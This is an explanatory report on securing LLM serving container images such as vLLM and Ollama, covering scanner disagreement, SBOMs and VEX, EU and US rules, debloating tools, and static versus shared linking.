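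Vulnerability databases don't always use the same name for the same software. GCVE's entry for the vLLM flaw CVE-2025-66448 gives the supplier as "vllm-project" and marks vLLM's catalogue name as guessed, while another GCVE record uses "vllm:vllm". A scanner that searches for one exact catalogue name can miss flaws filed under the other, although scanners that match packages by their PyPI names avoid this problem.

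Linux distributors also build several packages from one set of source code and often record flaws under the source's name. A scanner can then report flaws in code that a package doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues scanned a TensorFlow image for serving models and got 887 alerts, 462 of them for linux-libc-dev. That package comes from the Linux kernel's source but contains only header files, which compilers use to build programs. The kernel runs on the host, so more than half of the alerts concerned code that was not in the image.

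Version numbers mislead when a distributor backports a fix, meaning it adds the fix to an old version instead of moving to a new one. Debian 9 has OpenSSL 1.1.0l, from 2019, but Debian was still adding security fixes to it in October 2025. A scanner that checks only the version number will report flaws that Debian has already fixed. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) measured this effect in Python packages. Judged by version number, 61 of the 70 packages that included PCRE2, a text-matching library, had a certain flaw. Tracing each copy to the exact distribution package it came from reduced the count to two. Tracing made no difference for HDF5, a data-storage library, because most of the faulty copies came straight from the original project.

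An image's layers can also make scan results confusing. In the vLLM forum thread *Critical security issues reported by Prisma regarding Python 3.8*, a user's scanner reported Python 3.8 flaws in the vLLM 0.10.0 image, which runs Python 3.12. The user suspected that the scanner had read an old layer and considered ignoring the alerts. The suspicion may be right, but nobody in the thread searched the image for a second copy of Python. One reply suggested running `python --version`, which would not have found one.

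### Libraries hidden inside wheels

Some software in an image has no package record. A Python wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, so its developers can't assume that the user's machine has the right shared libraries. The tool auditwheel solves this by copying the libraries into the wheel. It adds part of a hash to each file name, so that libxml.so.2.9.1 becomes libxml-3998bec4.so.2.9.1, and edits the package's compiled code to load the copy. Common scanners miss the copy because the system's package manager didn't install it and Python's ordinary metadata has no place to describe it.

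The wheel for Pillow contains 16 bundled libraries, according to PEP 770, a Python standard for recording them. *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* (Larson, 2025) reports that OSV-Scanner and Syft found none of them when scanning an installation of Pillow. One was libwebp, which in 2023 had a flaw that attackers were exploiting and could reach through Pillow. An administrator who updated only the system's libwebp would still have had the faulty copy inside Pillow.

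Alexopoulos and colleagues examined the 100,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 included a library that Linux distributions also supply, but almost 29% of all the packages depended on at least one of those 1,878. Besides Pillow, vLLM requires OpenCV and PyTorch. OpenCV includes its own copy of OpenSSL's libcrypto, and PyTorch includes a library from the GCC compiler project.

These files are fairly easy to find, because auditwheel puts them in a folder whose name ends in ".libs", but they are harder to identify. The researchers' tool, PyXSieve, first compares each file with a database of old distribution packages. If that fails, it tries to extract a version number from the file, which it can do for the 50 most common library names. It identified 63.1% of the copies. The rest were mostly rare libraries, which package developers often build from source.

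Many of the copies are probably old. A lot of projects build their wheels with cibuildwheel, which uses a ready-made container with its own system libraries. Of 872 such projects, 654 had pinned cibuildwheel to a specific version, and the median pinned project was 286 days behind. Unless the build updates the container's packages first, a wheel published today can contain libraries from nine months ago.

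### Component lists inside wheels

PEP 770, accepted in April 2025, lets developers declare these libraries in a folder called "sboms" in the wheel's metadata. Larson, who wrote the standard, rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel that fills this folder automatically. A scanner then found all the bundled libraries.

Later that year, Larson counted more than 300 PyPI projects that provided such lists (*PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*). Nobody seems to have published a count for serving packages, so an auditor has to open each wheel and look for the folder. The PyPI count should grow because auditwheel and cibuildwheel now support the standard, but older releases won't gain a list.

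New lists can still have gaps. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, auditwheel lists the libraries that it copies from system packages but not those that developers build from source. It therefore omits OpenCV's copy of libcrypto, which the researchers found at version 1.1.1w, part of an OpenSSL series whose public support ended in September 2023. It usually omits FFmpeg too, since developers had built 51 of the 53 copies in the study from source. An auditor who finds a list in a wheel could easily assume that it is complete.

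Packages written in Rust need a different list. Maturin is a build tool for such packages, and its documentation page *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)* describes a list that covers the whole tree of Rust dependencies. This could help with packages like tokenizers, one of vLLM's direct dependencies.

A company that builds a whole image from source can produce a fuller inventory. Chainguard's *vllm-openai* lists 617 components in the company's own vLLM image. The image contains fewer than 617 separate pieces of software because some appear twice in the list. The video codec aom, for example, has entries as both a source project and a system package.

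### How far do the tools disagree?

The largest comparison of scanners is *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026), which ran three scanners on 52,895 widely used images. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven tools on 48 images. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested SBOM generators on Python projects whose packages were already known, and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared GitHub's SBOM generator with Microsoft's.

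| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapelinski and colleagues | flaws reported by Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner | 2.7% reported by all three, 66.8% by only one |
| Churakova and colleagues | flaws reported by each pair of tools | 69% overlap for the best pair, Trivy and Grype; none for some pairs |
| *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* | packages found in Python projects | 58.5% for the best tool, 43% for the next; 33% consistency between the two |
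| *Beyond Compliance* | components found by two SBOM tools | agreement on most components in most languages, less on versions; 43% overlap for PHP |

The 2.7% figure probably overstates the disagreement. Databases can list the same flaw under different identifiers, and Kapelinski and colleagues do not mention merging these. Trivy also failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies were competing for the same cache.

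The choice of database explains much of the remaining difference. Churakova and colleagues found that tools with similar databases agreed more, and that no other factor they tested mattered as much. Even a single tool could give different results for an image and for the SBOM it made from that image, and the closest match was 86.7%.

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners with different databases, because the best single scanner reported only 66.9% of the flaws. But the combined report will also contain both scanners' false alarms.

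There is less evidence on machine-learning images. Zhang and colleagues found that Trivy and Grype reported similar flaw totals for 15 of them, but the two tools may not have found the same flaws. Those images also date from 2020 to 2022.

Lock files make SBOMs of Python packages much more reliable. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, studied 2,414 open-source projects in four languages and found that SBOM tools gave accurate and consistent results when they read lock files. But the researchers scored the tools against those lock files, so a tool that missed all 16 libraries inside Pillow would still have received a perfect score.

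*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that tools for JavaScript and Rust also disagreed more without a lock file, and sometimes produced an empty SBOM. None of the tools filled in the mandatory supplier field, so an operator has to find out separately whose accounts can deliver code to a server.

### Which flaws matter?

Kapelinski and colleagues' scanners reported at least one critical flaw in 93.4% of the images. A rule that blocks every image with a critical alert would therefore block almost everything, so someone has to judge which alerts matter on a particular server. For February's video flaw in vLLM, the questions and answers look like this:

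| Question | Answer for the video flaw |
|---|---|
| Is the faulty code in the image? | Yes, if OpenCV's wheel includes the faulty decoder, even when no scanner lists it |
| Does the server load it? | Only if the engine uses OpenCV's video code |
| Can a request reach it? | Only if the server offers a video model |
| Can an attacker exploit it? | Yes in a default installation, which leaked a memory address and required no login |

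A "no" to any of these questions makes the flaw less urgent, but the answers can change even if the packages don't. For example, the decoder becomes reachable if an operator starts serving a video model.

A scanner that only compares versions can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of scppin, a Python package on a Debian machine. The scanner Trivy reported a flaw in the machine's copy of libcairo, a graphics library, although scppin never calls the affected function. Trivy missed a flaw in the copy of libxml2 inside igraph, a package that scppin needs, although a scppin function that loads a network from a file can reach the faulty code.

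Most alerts may be false alarms of this sort. Zhou and colleagues checked a set of alerts by hand and judged 92.0% of them false, mainly because the program could not reach the faulty code. Tracing the calls between functions removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, that would leave eight real ones and about 35 false ones.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar share. Of the 3,831 packages they identified that required a package version containing a faulty library, only 312 (8%) could reach the flaw. But 3,424 of them depended on Pillow, and just 3% of those could reach its faulty font code. Among the other 407, about half could reach the flaw. An operator therefore can't assume that, for any given library, nine in ten alerts are harmless.

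Tracing calls can also wrongly suggest that a flaw doesn't matter, because Python programs can choose functions while they run and an analysis of the code may miss those calls. Zhou and colleagues add that the main vulnerability databases often don't record which function is faulty, so someone has to work that out for each flaw.

An operator who knows what a server does can sometimes judge a flaw without such analysis. Chainguard lists open flaws in its vLLM image for sqlite, perl, setuptools and Python itself, but none for vLLM. A user's prompt probably can't reach perl or setuptools, so an operator could reasonably look at Python and sqlite first.

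### Can operators trust "not affected"?

Suppliers can use a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to publish their own judgement of whether a flaw affects their product. Each statement identifies a product, a flaw and a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A scanner can read these statements and hide the alerts that the supplier has ruled out. This can save a lot of work, since the supplier often knows best which files and build options went into an image.

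But VEX is only a format, as Zhou and colleagues point out. It verifies nothing and moves the work from the user to the supplier. Suppliers also have a reason to be optimistic, because each "not affected" status spares them a fix and makes their product look better. Sometimes they have no answer yet. Chainguard's *CGA-rf7w-9jj5-fvgf*, an advisory on a vLLM flaw with a severity of 7.5, lists the status as "Under investigation".

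Ray, a framework that vLLM can use to spread a model over several machines, shows the risk of relying on a supplier's view of whether a flaw matters. CVE-2023-48022 lets anyone who can reach Ray's job interface run code. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed the entry, arguing that Ray was meant only for strictly controlled networks. Some users put it on the open internet anyway, and attackers found it. According to GCVE, decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit the flaw on October 27, 2026, but the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. An operator who checked only that catalogue would also have missed the danger.

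A supplier can add a reason to a VEX statement, and some reasons are easier to check than others. An auditor can search the image's files to check a claim that the faulty component isn't there. A claim that attackers can't reach the code is harder to check, because whether they can depends on the operator's models, settings and network, which the supplier may not know. In its statement on the flashinfer-jit-cache flaw, Red Hat lists OpenShift AI as not affected but doesn't explain why, so a customer has to trust the company or examine the build.

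### What does the law require?

Bufalino and colleagues warn of "alleged compliance", in which a supplier's SBOM formally meets a standard but is too ambiguous for other companies' tools to use. This problem matters more as governments make SBOMs a legal requirement.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial software and connected devices sold in the EU. It came into force on December 10, 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. From December 11, 2027, they must also have an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. They must give it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

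This is a low minimum for a serving image. A company selling a product based on vLLM 0.21.0 could probably meet it for the engine by listing the 69 direct dependencies. That list would include Pillow but none of the libraries inside it.

The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who contribute to vLLM or llama.cpp don't have to provide an SBOM. Foundations that support such projects have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. A company like Red Hat that sells a packaged version of vLLM must meet the full requirements. Companies that only sell access to a model over the internet are mostly outside the Act, unless the server is part of a product they sell, such as an app.

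The United States has no general SBOM law. A 2021 executive order on the software that federal agencies buy led the government to publish minimum contents for an SBOM that July. These include each component's supplier, a field that *Mind the Gap* found empty in every tool's output. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rules that had resulted from the order, and each agency now decides whether to ask its suppliers for an SBOM. Such requests don't apply to open-source projects that sell nothing to the government.

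## How much of a serving container is unused, and what does removing it achieve?

A server usually runs one engine on one type of GPU, but its container image may also hold compilers, system tools and GPU code for several other chips. Debloating means removing code or files that a given use doesn't need. It can shrink an image by several gigabytes, but most of those bytes have little to do with security, and some of the most useful removals save almost no space.

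### How big are today's images?

In the vLLM forum thread *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?*, a user reported that size for the official vLLM image. The post has no date or version number, so today's image may be a different size. NVIDIA's catalogue page for its own vLLM image lists the exact size of each release. Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* describes an image built on a very small edition of SUSE's Linux.

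Images for AMD GPUs vary even more. Red Hat has a work ticket, *Investigate and reduce the size of rhaiis rocm image*, to find and remove unnecessary tools from a vLLM image. Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation welcomed a new AMD image because earlier ones had exceeded 20 GB.

| Image | Version or date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's official image | not given | 12.64 GB |
| NVIDIA's vLLM image | December 2025 | 5.51 GB compressed |
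| NVIDIA's vLLM image | July 2026 | 9.46 GB compressed |
| Rancher's vLLM image | vLLM 0.13.0 | 5.7 GB |
| Red Hat's vLLM image for AMD GPUs | product version 3.2 | about 30 GB |
| AMD's vLLM image | ROCm 6.3 | 7.7 GB compressed |

An image takes up more space once unpacked, so the compressed sizes are not directly comparable with the others. NVIDIA's image grew by 72% in seven months. The biggest increase, from 6.08 to 8.31 GB, came between the February and March releases.

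Machine-learning software takes up most of a serving container. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* lists CUDA 13.1.1, PyTorch, FlashInfer and FlashAttention alongside the vLLM engine. Compilers and other development tools can add several gigabytes. In AWS Labs' guide *Optimizing container images size*, a PyTorch image is 6.66 GB with these tools and 3.03 GB without them.

### The Chalmers container study

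The most detailed measurements of unused files come from images older than vLLM. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology, studied 15 containers with 2020 to 2022 versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Four served models, and the others trained or adapted them. The researchers ran each container's task, logged which files the programs opened, deleted the rest and checked that the task still worked.

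The unused share here is the size of the deleted files divided by the container's original size. A container serving BERT, a language model, shrank from 4.54 to 1.90 GB, so its unused share was 58%. Across all 15 containers, which measured 4.5 to 15.1 GB, the share ranged from 36% to 80%. The unused files held between 66% and 99% of the known flaws.

| Serving container | Original size | Unused share | Known flaws before | Known flaws after |
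|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe with BERT | 4.54 GB | 58% | 693 | 46 |
| TorchServe with ResNet, an image classifier | 4.49 GB | 57% | 692 | 33 |
| TensorFlow Serving with BERT | 8.43 GB | 73% | 887 | 8 |
| TensorFlow Serving with ResNet | 8.43 GB | 53% | 887 | 8 |

Most of the unused bytes were in machine-learning packages, while most of the known flaws were in ordinary system packages. The 30 packages with the most unused data were all for machine learning, and 27 of them were for GPUs. In the TensorFlow Serving image, the kernel header package linux-libc-dev accounted for 462 of the 887 alerts but took up less than 5 MB. cuDNN took up about 1.55 GB, and the BERT task used less than 1% of it. Deleting the unused part of cuDNN would have saved about 300 times as much space as deleting linux-libc-dev, but would hardly have changed the number of known flaws.

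Zhang and colleagues suggest that machine-learning packages may have few reported flaws because researchers have examined them less, so the low number does not prove that they are safer. Their summary lists 218 flaws for one version of TensorFlow but one for PyTorch and none for any NVIDIA library. NVIDIA has since disclosed several in nvJPEG alone.

The percentages also don't account for severity. Across the 15 containers combined, trimming removed 76% of all flaws, 43% of those rated high and only 21% of those rated critical (53 of 250). These totals count some flaws several times because the containers came from eight images. Even so, most of the critical flaws were in files that the tasks needed, so the operator could have removed them only by updating the software.

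Trimming also interfered with the scanners. Trivy and Grype rely on package records, which the debloating tool can delete because the containers' tasks never open them. A scanner may then report almost no flaws in an image that still contains faulty code. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their own scanner, which checked whether the files linked to each flaw found in the original image were still present. An operator who trims an image this way should make the SBOM first or set the tool to keep the package records.

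### Removing GPU code for other chips

Deleting whole files does little for large libraries, because a program has to open the file even if it needs only a few functions. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore presented Negativa-ML, a tool that removes code from inside shared libraries. For GPU code it works as follows:

1. **Record the functions.** The operator runs the model while the tool notes the name of each GPU function that the CPU starts. A program has to look up each function by name before it first uses it, so the tool only needs to watch those lookups.
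2. **Find the blocks.** Compilers group GPU functions into blocks, each built for one generation of chip. NVIDIA does not publish the layout of these files, so the tool uses NVIDIA's own inspection program to list the functions in each block and work out where the block sits in the file.
3. **Choose what to keep.** The tool keeps a block only if it suits the server's GPU and contains at least one recorded function. Some GPU functions start others without a lookup by the CPU. The compiler puts those in the same block as the function that starts them, so they survive too.
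4. **Blank the rest.** The tool overwrites the other blocks with zeros and shrinks the file, while keeping the remaining code at its original memory addresses.

An earlier tool, Negativa, does the same for functions that run on the CPU. Zhang and Ali-Eldin used both methods on vLLM 0.6.3 while it served Meta's Llama 2 on one NVIDIA T4 GPU. The engine used 170 shared libraries totaling 3,884 MB. Trimming cut their size by 48%, removing about 1.4 GB of GPU code and 0.5 GB of CPU code. The process took about 12 minutes, and the trimmed engine gave the same output as before. The reduction was 47% on a newer H100 GPU and reached 54% when vLLM ran nine larger models across eight A100 GPUs.

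In every one of Zhang and Ali-Eldin's main tests, more than 80% of the GPU blocks that the tool removed were for other chips. One PyTorch library contained code for six GPU generations. The study did not measure security, but a GPU can't load code built for a different generation, so removing that code takes almost nothing away from an attacker.

The CPU code matters more because attackers who exploit a memory error, such as February's video flaw, often build a program out of short pieces of code already in memory. Negativa-ML removed 93% of the CPU functions in vLLM's libraries, which leaves fewer pieces to use. But about 60,000 functions remained, and an attacker may need only a few pieces.

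*MERGESHUFFLE*, a later paper by the same researchers (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026), describes a tool that rebuilds a library from the parts a program uses and fills unused space with an instruction that stops the program. The tool cut a set of PyTorch libraries to about 40% of its original size. The researchers also ran one direct security test, in which they installed the compromised version of XZ, a compression library where an attacker had hidden a backdoor in 2024. The backdoor gave anyone with the attacker's key access to a server through SSH.

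The researchers recorded an ordinary SSH login and rebuilt the library from the code that login used. Ordinary logins still worked, but the backdoor did not, because its code for accepting the attacker's key had not run during the recording. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so a recording would have included it as code the server needs. Trimming based on recorded use can therefore remove malware only if it stays inactive during the recording.

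### How to make a minimal image

Operators can also avoid most of the unused files by not putting them in the image. AWS Labs recommends a build with separate stages, which an operator can combine with other measures:

1. Install and compile everything in a build stage, using a full-sized image with compilers.
2. Start a second stage from a small base image and copy in only the finished packages and the program. The compilers and temporary files stay behind.
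3. Choose a base without a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a package manager.
4. Compile GPU code only for the type of GPU in the server.
5. Run the program under an ordinary account instead of root.

Small details can complicate removal. The AWS Labs example, for instance, starts its web server through a shell, so an operator who removed the shell would also have to change the start command.

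vLLM's *Using Docker* explains that the standard build compiles code for all supported GPU types. An example build for ARM processors limits this to two types and produces an image of 6.93 GB. Comparing it with the 12.64 GB figure would be misleading, since the processor and probably the vLLM version are different. The setting also affects only the code that the build compiles. If the build installs a ready-made PyTorch wheel, the image still contains PyTorch's code for other chips.

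The official vLLM image runs as root by default for backward compatibility. It includes a non-root account called vllm, which an operator can select with one option when starting the container. A separate build option makes this account the default.

How an operator starts the container can matter more than what is in it. For AMD GPUs, vLLM's example command turns off the filter that limits which system calls a container can make to the host's kernel. For Intel GPUs, the example uses a "privileged" container, which has access to nearly everything on the host. An attacker who takes over a privileged container may not need a shell or a compiler to reach the rest of the machine. The NVIDIA example is less risky, but it shares the host's inter-process memory with the container. Operators can avoid that by giving the container its own shared-memory area.

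### Which attack steps does each removal stop?

If an attacker uses February's video flaw to take control of vLLM in a minimal image, a ready-made attack program that tries to start a shell will fail. But the attacker still controls a running program with access to Python, the model's weights and the users' prompts, and may have a network connection. Someone who knows the image has no shell can write an attack that does not need one.

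| What the operator removes | What becomes harder | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| shell | running ordinary system commands | run Python code or call the operating system directly |
| package manager | installing more tools | download files with Python |
| compiler | building tools on the server | bring tools that are already compiled |
| unused Python packages | using malware or flaws in those packages | attack the packages that remain |
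| GPU code for other chips | almost nothing | everything they could do before |
| root account | changing system files inside the container | read whatever the engine can read |

Removing the shell, package manager and compiler mainly slows an attacker who has already got in. It may stop automated attacks that rely on these tools, and it helps defenders spot intrusions, because they can search the logs for attempts to start the missing shell.

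These removals do even less against malicious packages. The LiteLLM malware from March was Python code, so it needed no shell or compiler. Leaving LiteLLM out of the engine's image would have stopped the malware there. The operator also has to leave the package out of the build stage, because malware that runs during the build can change other files before the operator copies them into the final image.

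Running the container's programs under an ordinary account would probably not have stopped attacks on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit either, because the toolkit finishes its work before any of those programs start.

### Engines that compile code at run time

vLLM can't easily do without a compiler. In the forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*, a reply that appears to come from a vLLM developer gives the reason. PyTorch's torch.compile feature, the Triton compiler and FlashInfer all compile GPU code on the server, to suit the particular model and chip. This avoids shipping an enormous file with code for every combination, but the image has to include nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler, and gcc, a general one. The reply concedes that the image could be slimmer and asks for help, because the team has many competing priorities.

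At least part of the extra size was meant to be temporary. A copy of vLLM's build file in another thread, *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*, contains a note to return to a smaller base image once FlashInfer's precompiled package works properly.

Operators can now install precompiled FlashInfer code with a single command. According to vLLM, an engine without it may spend several extra minutes compiling at startup on recent GPUs. FlashInfer will not load unless the precompiled code exactly matches its installed version, so operators have to rerun the command after every upgrade.

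This covers only FlashInfer, so torch.compile and Triton still need their own tools. It may not always be enough for FlashInfer either. A user in the thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?* got a compilation error on a server without CUDA's header files, despite having installed what they thought was a package of precompiled FlashInfer code. AWS Labs warns that images without run-time compilation may fall back on slower code, and recommends measuring the speed of a smaller image before adopting it.

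Replacing a compiler with precompiled code also means that the operator has to trust whoever built that code. One such package is flashinfer-jit-cache, whose unclaimed name on PyPI had put vLLM's image builds at risk. For most operators, installing a precompiled package is probably a larger risk than leaving a compiler on the server for an intruder to use, unless they pin the package's hash and control which index supplies it.

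Each new vLLM container normally compiles the model's code again. vLLM's suggested way to avoid this is to keep the compiled code in a storage volume that later containers can use. Anyone who can write to that volume may be able to place code there for the next server to run. The operator should therefore give each deployment its own volume and keep other programs out of it. A container with no writable storage would be safer in principle, but vLLM would have nowhere to save newly compiled code.

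### When trimming breaks the program

A tool that relies on recorded use can keep only what was used during recording. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this goes wrong in 11 programs, including the web server nginx. Two researchers separately trimmed each program by hand, keeping only the code for one chosen function and the error handling it needed. They agreed closely on what to remove. In nginx, serving plain web pages needed about 35,000 of 80,000 lines.

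The researchers used these hand-trimmed versions to score seven automatic tools. Some delete whatever goes unused in a set of test runs, while others analyse the code without running it.

| Tool | How it decides | Needed code it removed, on average | Unneeded code it kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | test runs | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Blade | test runs | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
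| Cov | test runs | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
| CovA | test runs and code analysis | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| Trimmer | code analysis | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
| LMCAS | code analysis | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| OCCAM | code analysis | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

In the worst case, a tool guided by test runs removed 94% of the lines it should have kept. The researchers examined an eighth tool, RAZOR, by hand because it works on compiled files, which they could not reliably match to the source code.

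Many of the mistakes would not show up in an ordinary test. Blade removed the locks that stop a sorting program's threads from changing the same data at once, which might cause a failure only under heavy load. Cov removed the error message for failing to create a folder because no test had made the operating system refuse to create one. A version of the compression program gzip, trimmed to only unpack files, would delete the original file without producing a compressed one if someone asked it to compress. While trimming the file-deletion program rm, Blade removed a check that keeps rm from moving into parent folders. Its next test run deleted one of the test container's system folders and crashed the process.

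More test runs would help with some of these errors but not all. To keep the code that handles a full disk, for example, someone has to fill the disk during a test. Bilal and colleagues also cite Brown and others' 2024 comparison of ten tools, in which only 22% of attempts on complex programs succeeded.

None of the 11 programs was a serving engine, and neither Negativa-ML nor MergeShuffle was among the tools. But both of these tools depend on recorded runs, so they could make the same kind of mistake. Zhang and Ali-Eldin recorded vLLM handling one request at a time and checked the trimmed version with the same task. A busy server handles many requests together, and GPU libraries may choose different functions for larger batches. A trimmed library could therefore pass the test and fail under real traffic.

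The GPU code that can be removed also depends on the model. The researchers compared the GPU functions that different tasks used in PyTorch's main library. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of functions both used by the number either used. Running and training the same small image model gave a score of 0.42, while Llama 2 scored no more than 0.08 against any other task. The scores for CPU functions were all above 0.7. An operator who changes models would probably have to repeat the GPU trimming, although two similar language models may share more functions than the models compared here.

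Tools that remove whole files have also had trouble with GPU software. Zhang and colleagues tried DockerSlim, a popular tool for shrinking containers, but it deleted GPU libraries that the programs needed and broke the containers. They used Cimplifier instead, which failed on some containers until they improved how it tracked open files.

For a public server, a missing function is also a security problem. MergeShuffle fills unused space with an instruction that stops the program, so an attacker who finds a request that needs a removed function might be able to crash the server repeatedly. Normal test requests rarely trigger the code that rejects damaged images or malformed text, so that code is especially easy to remove by mistake, even though hostile requests often trigger it.

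Removing individual functions can still block an attack. If an operator had trimmed the media libraries in a vLLM image with only ordinary videos as test inputs, the tool would probably have removed the JPEG2000 decoder behind February's flaw. An attacker's video might then have crashed the server instead of taking it over. Deleting whole files would not have helped, because the decoder shares its file with code the server needs.

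### Hardened images and altered files

Several companies sell trimmed images. Chainguard describes its containers as having "low-to-no CVEs", and its list for the vLLM image shows seven known flaws, two of them rated high. One of these is in glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use. The figures come from the seller, which does not give a count for the official image alongside them. A buyer can get a fairer comparison by scanning both images on the same day with the same tools.

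Chainguard's pages also show that its hardened vLLM image still has to contain tools such as the compilers gcc and nvcc. The image's component list includes the bash shell, although the company writes that its minimal images typically have no shell or package manager. For speech models, Chainguard instructs users to run pip inside the container, so the image has a package installer too.

A small base image does not remove flaws in the engine. The first nine flaws in Rancher's list for its vLLM 0.13.0 image are all in vLLM or other Python packages, and all are rated critical or high. The only critical one is probably February's video flaw, since the list gives 0.14.1 as the fixed version. An operator of this image would improve security more by upgrading vLLM than by removing further system packages.

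Many of the vulnerabilities that debloating removes, such as those listed for the kernel header files, were never dangerous because no request could reach them. Removing them still saves auditors work, but sellers overstate the benefit if they advertise the lower count as a measure of safety.

Editing a vendor's compiled files makes them harder to verify. NVIDIA signs its vLLM images and publishes a digest for each. If an operator blanks part of cuDNN, the file no longer matches NVIDIA's hash, and the signature does not cover the new image. An auditor who finds the mismatch can't tell authorised trimming from tampering unless the operator has kept the original file, the tool and the list of recorded functions. NVIDIA's support staff may also want to see a fault on the unmodified library before investigating it.

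An operator can get most of the security benefit without editing any libraries. They can run the engine under an ordinary account, avoid privileged containers, and leave out unneeded packages such as header files and SSH servers. These steps keep the vendors' files intact, so their hashes still match. GPU code for other chips takes up far more room, but the reason to remove it is to save storage and startup time rather than to improve security.

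## Is a statically linked server easier to secure?

The serving engines llama.cpp and Ollama, which builds on llama.cpp's code, run without Python, so they avoid a large Python installation. The developers of vLLM and LiteLLM are moving parts of their programs to Rust, a compiled language. A developer can link a compiled program statically, which leaves the operator with fewer files to protect. But the operator then depends more on whoever built the program for fixes and for knowing what is inside it.

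### What the linker does

A compiler turns each source file into an object file of machine code. An object file refers to functions in other files by name, and the linker connects those names to the actual code.

For static linking, the library is an archive of object files. The linker copies the ones the program needs, replaces each symbol name with an address and writes a single program file, so the operator never needs the library file.

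With shared linking, the linker writes only the library's file name into the program. Each time the program starts, the operating system's loader searches for a file with that name and connects the program to the library's functions. On Linux, the loader looks in the system's library folders, any folders listed in the program file, and any listed in the LD_LIBRARY_PATH environment variable. A program can also open more libraries while it runs.

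Suppose ten programs on one machine use the same image decoder:

| | Shared linking | Static linking |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk | ten programs and one decoder | ten programs, each containing a copy |
| What package records usually show | the decoder and its version | only the ten programs |
| Fixing a flaw in the decoder | replace one file, restart ten programs | rebuild, replace and restart ten programs |
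| Who supplies the fix | the decoder's distributor | the publisher of each program |

Suppose a server runs ten programs from different publishers, and all of them use the same decoder. If the decoder's developers fix a flaw on Monday and a Linux distributor packages the fix on Tuesday, an administrator using shared linking can install it that day and restart the programs, which otherwise keep the old code in memory. With static linking, each publisher has to release a new version. Nine might do so by Wednesday while the tenth takes a month, leaving the server vulnerable until then.

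The administrator also has to know which programs contain the decoder. If they have a 90% chance of recognising each one, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Containers remove much of this advantage of shared linking. If the ten programs run from ten separate images, each image has its own decoder file, and the operator has to rebuild all ten. Python wheels that bundle their own libraries, such as Pillow's, have a similar effect. An operator who runs one engine in one container therefore loses less by choosing a static build than an administrator who runs ten programs on an ordinary Linux machine does.

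Shared libraries can also spread a malicious update. The XZ backdoor threatened SSH servers on some Linux systems because those servers indirectly loaded the XZ compression library. A statically linked server would have included the backdoor only if someone had rebuilt it with the compromised version.

### What a single file prevents

An operator can record one hash for a statically linked server and check it before each start. Container users can do much the same with an image digest, so the single hash helps most on machines that run the server without a container.

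A static program also can't load a fake copy of a library it already contains. vLLM, by contrast, looks for the NCCL library in the LD_LIBRARY_PATH folders unless the operator gives an exact path, according to its *Environment Variables* documentation. An attacker who can change that variable, or write to one of the folders, could make vLLM load a malicious library with access to the weights and prompts.

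Researchers at Wiz used a related method against Ollama in 2024. Versions before 0.1.34 did not properly check the file identifiers they received from a model server, so a malicious server could make Ollama write files outside its model folder (CVE-2024-37032). In a container where Ollama ran as root, the researchers added their own library to a system file that lists libraries for the loader to add to every program. Ollama loaded their library the next time it started a process to run a model. The list would not have affected a fully static process, but an attacker who can write files as root usually has other ways to take over.

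A server without Python also can't run malicious Python startup files like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but its publisher's build machine may still run malicious code from dependencies. Cargo, Rust's build tool, runs build scripts supplied by a program's dependencies, and a malicious script could alter the finished program. Go's standard build command does not run code from dependencies, although the source code it compiles can still be malicious.

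Static linking therefore moves most of the dependency tree from the operator's server to the publisher's build machine. In March this would have protected operators who installed a prebuilt program that day, unless its publisher had rebuilt it that morning with the bad release. It would not have protected them from October's LiteLLM release, because the attackers built that release with LiteLLM's own pipeline.

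### Component lists inside the program

Go's build tools normally write the Go version, the build settings and a list of modules into every program, with each module's version and usually its hash. An auditor can print this information with `go version -m <file>`. Govulncheck, a scanner from Go's developers, compares the list with known vulnerabilities and can often check whether the program contains the vulnerable functions.

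The list covers only Go modules. Ollama also compiles C and C++ code derived from llama.cpp, and the list doesn't show that code's version. A Go scanner can therefore report no vulnerabilities without having checked the code that does most of the model's arithmetic.

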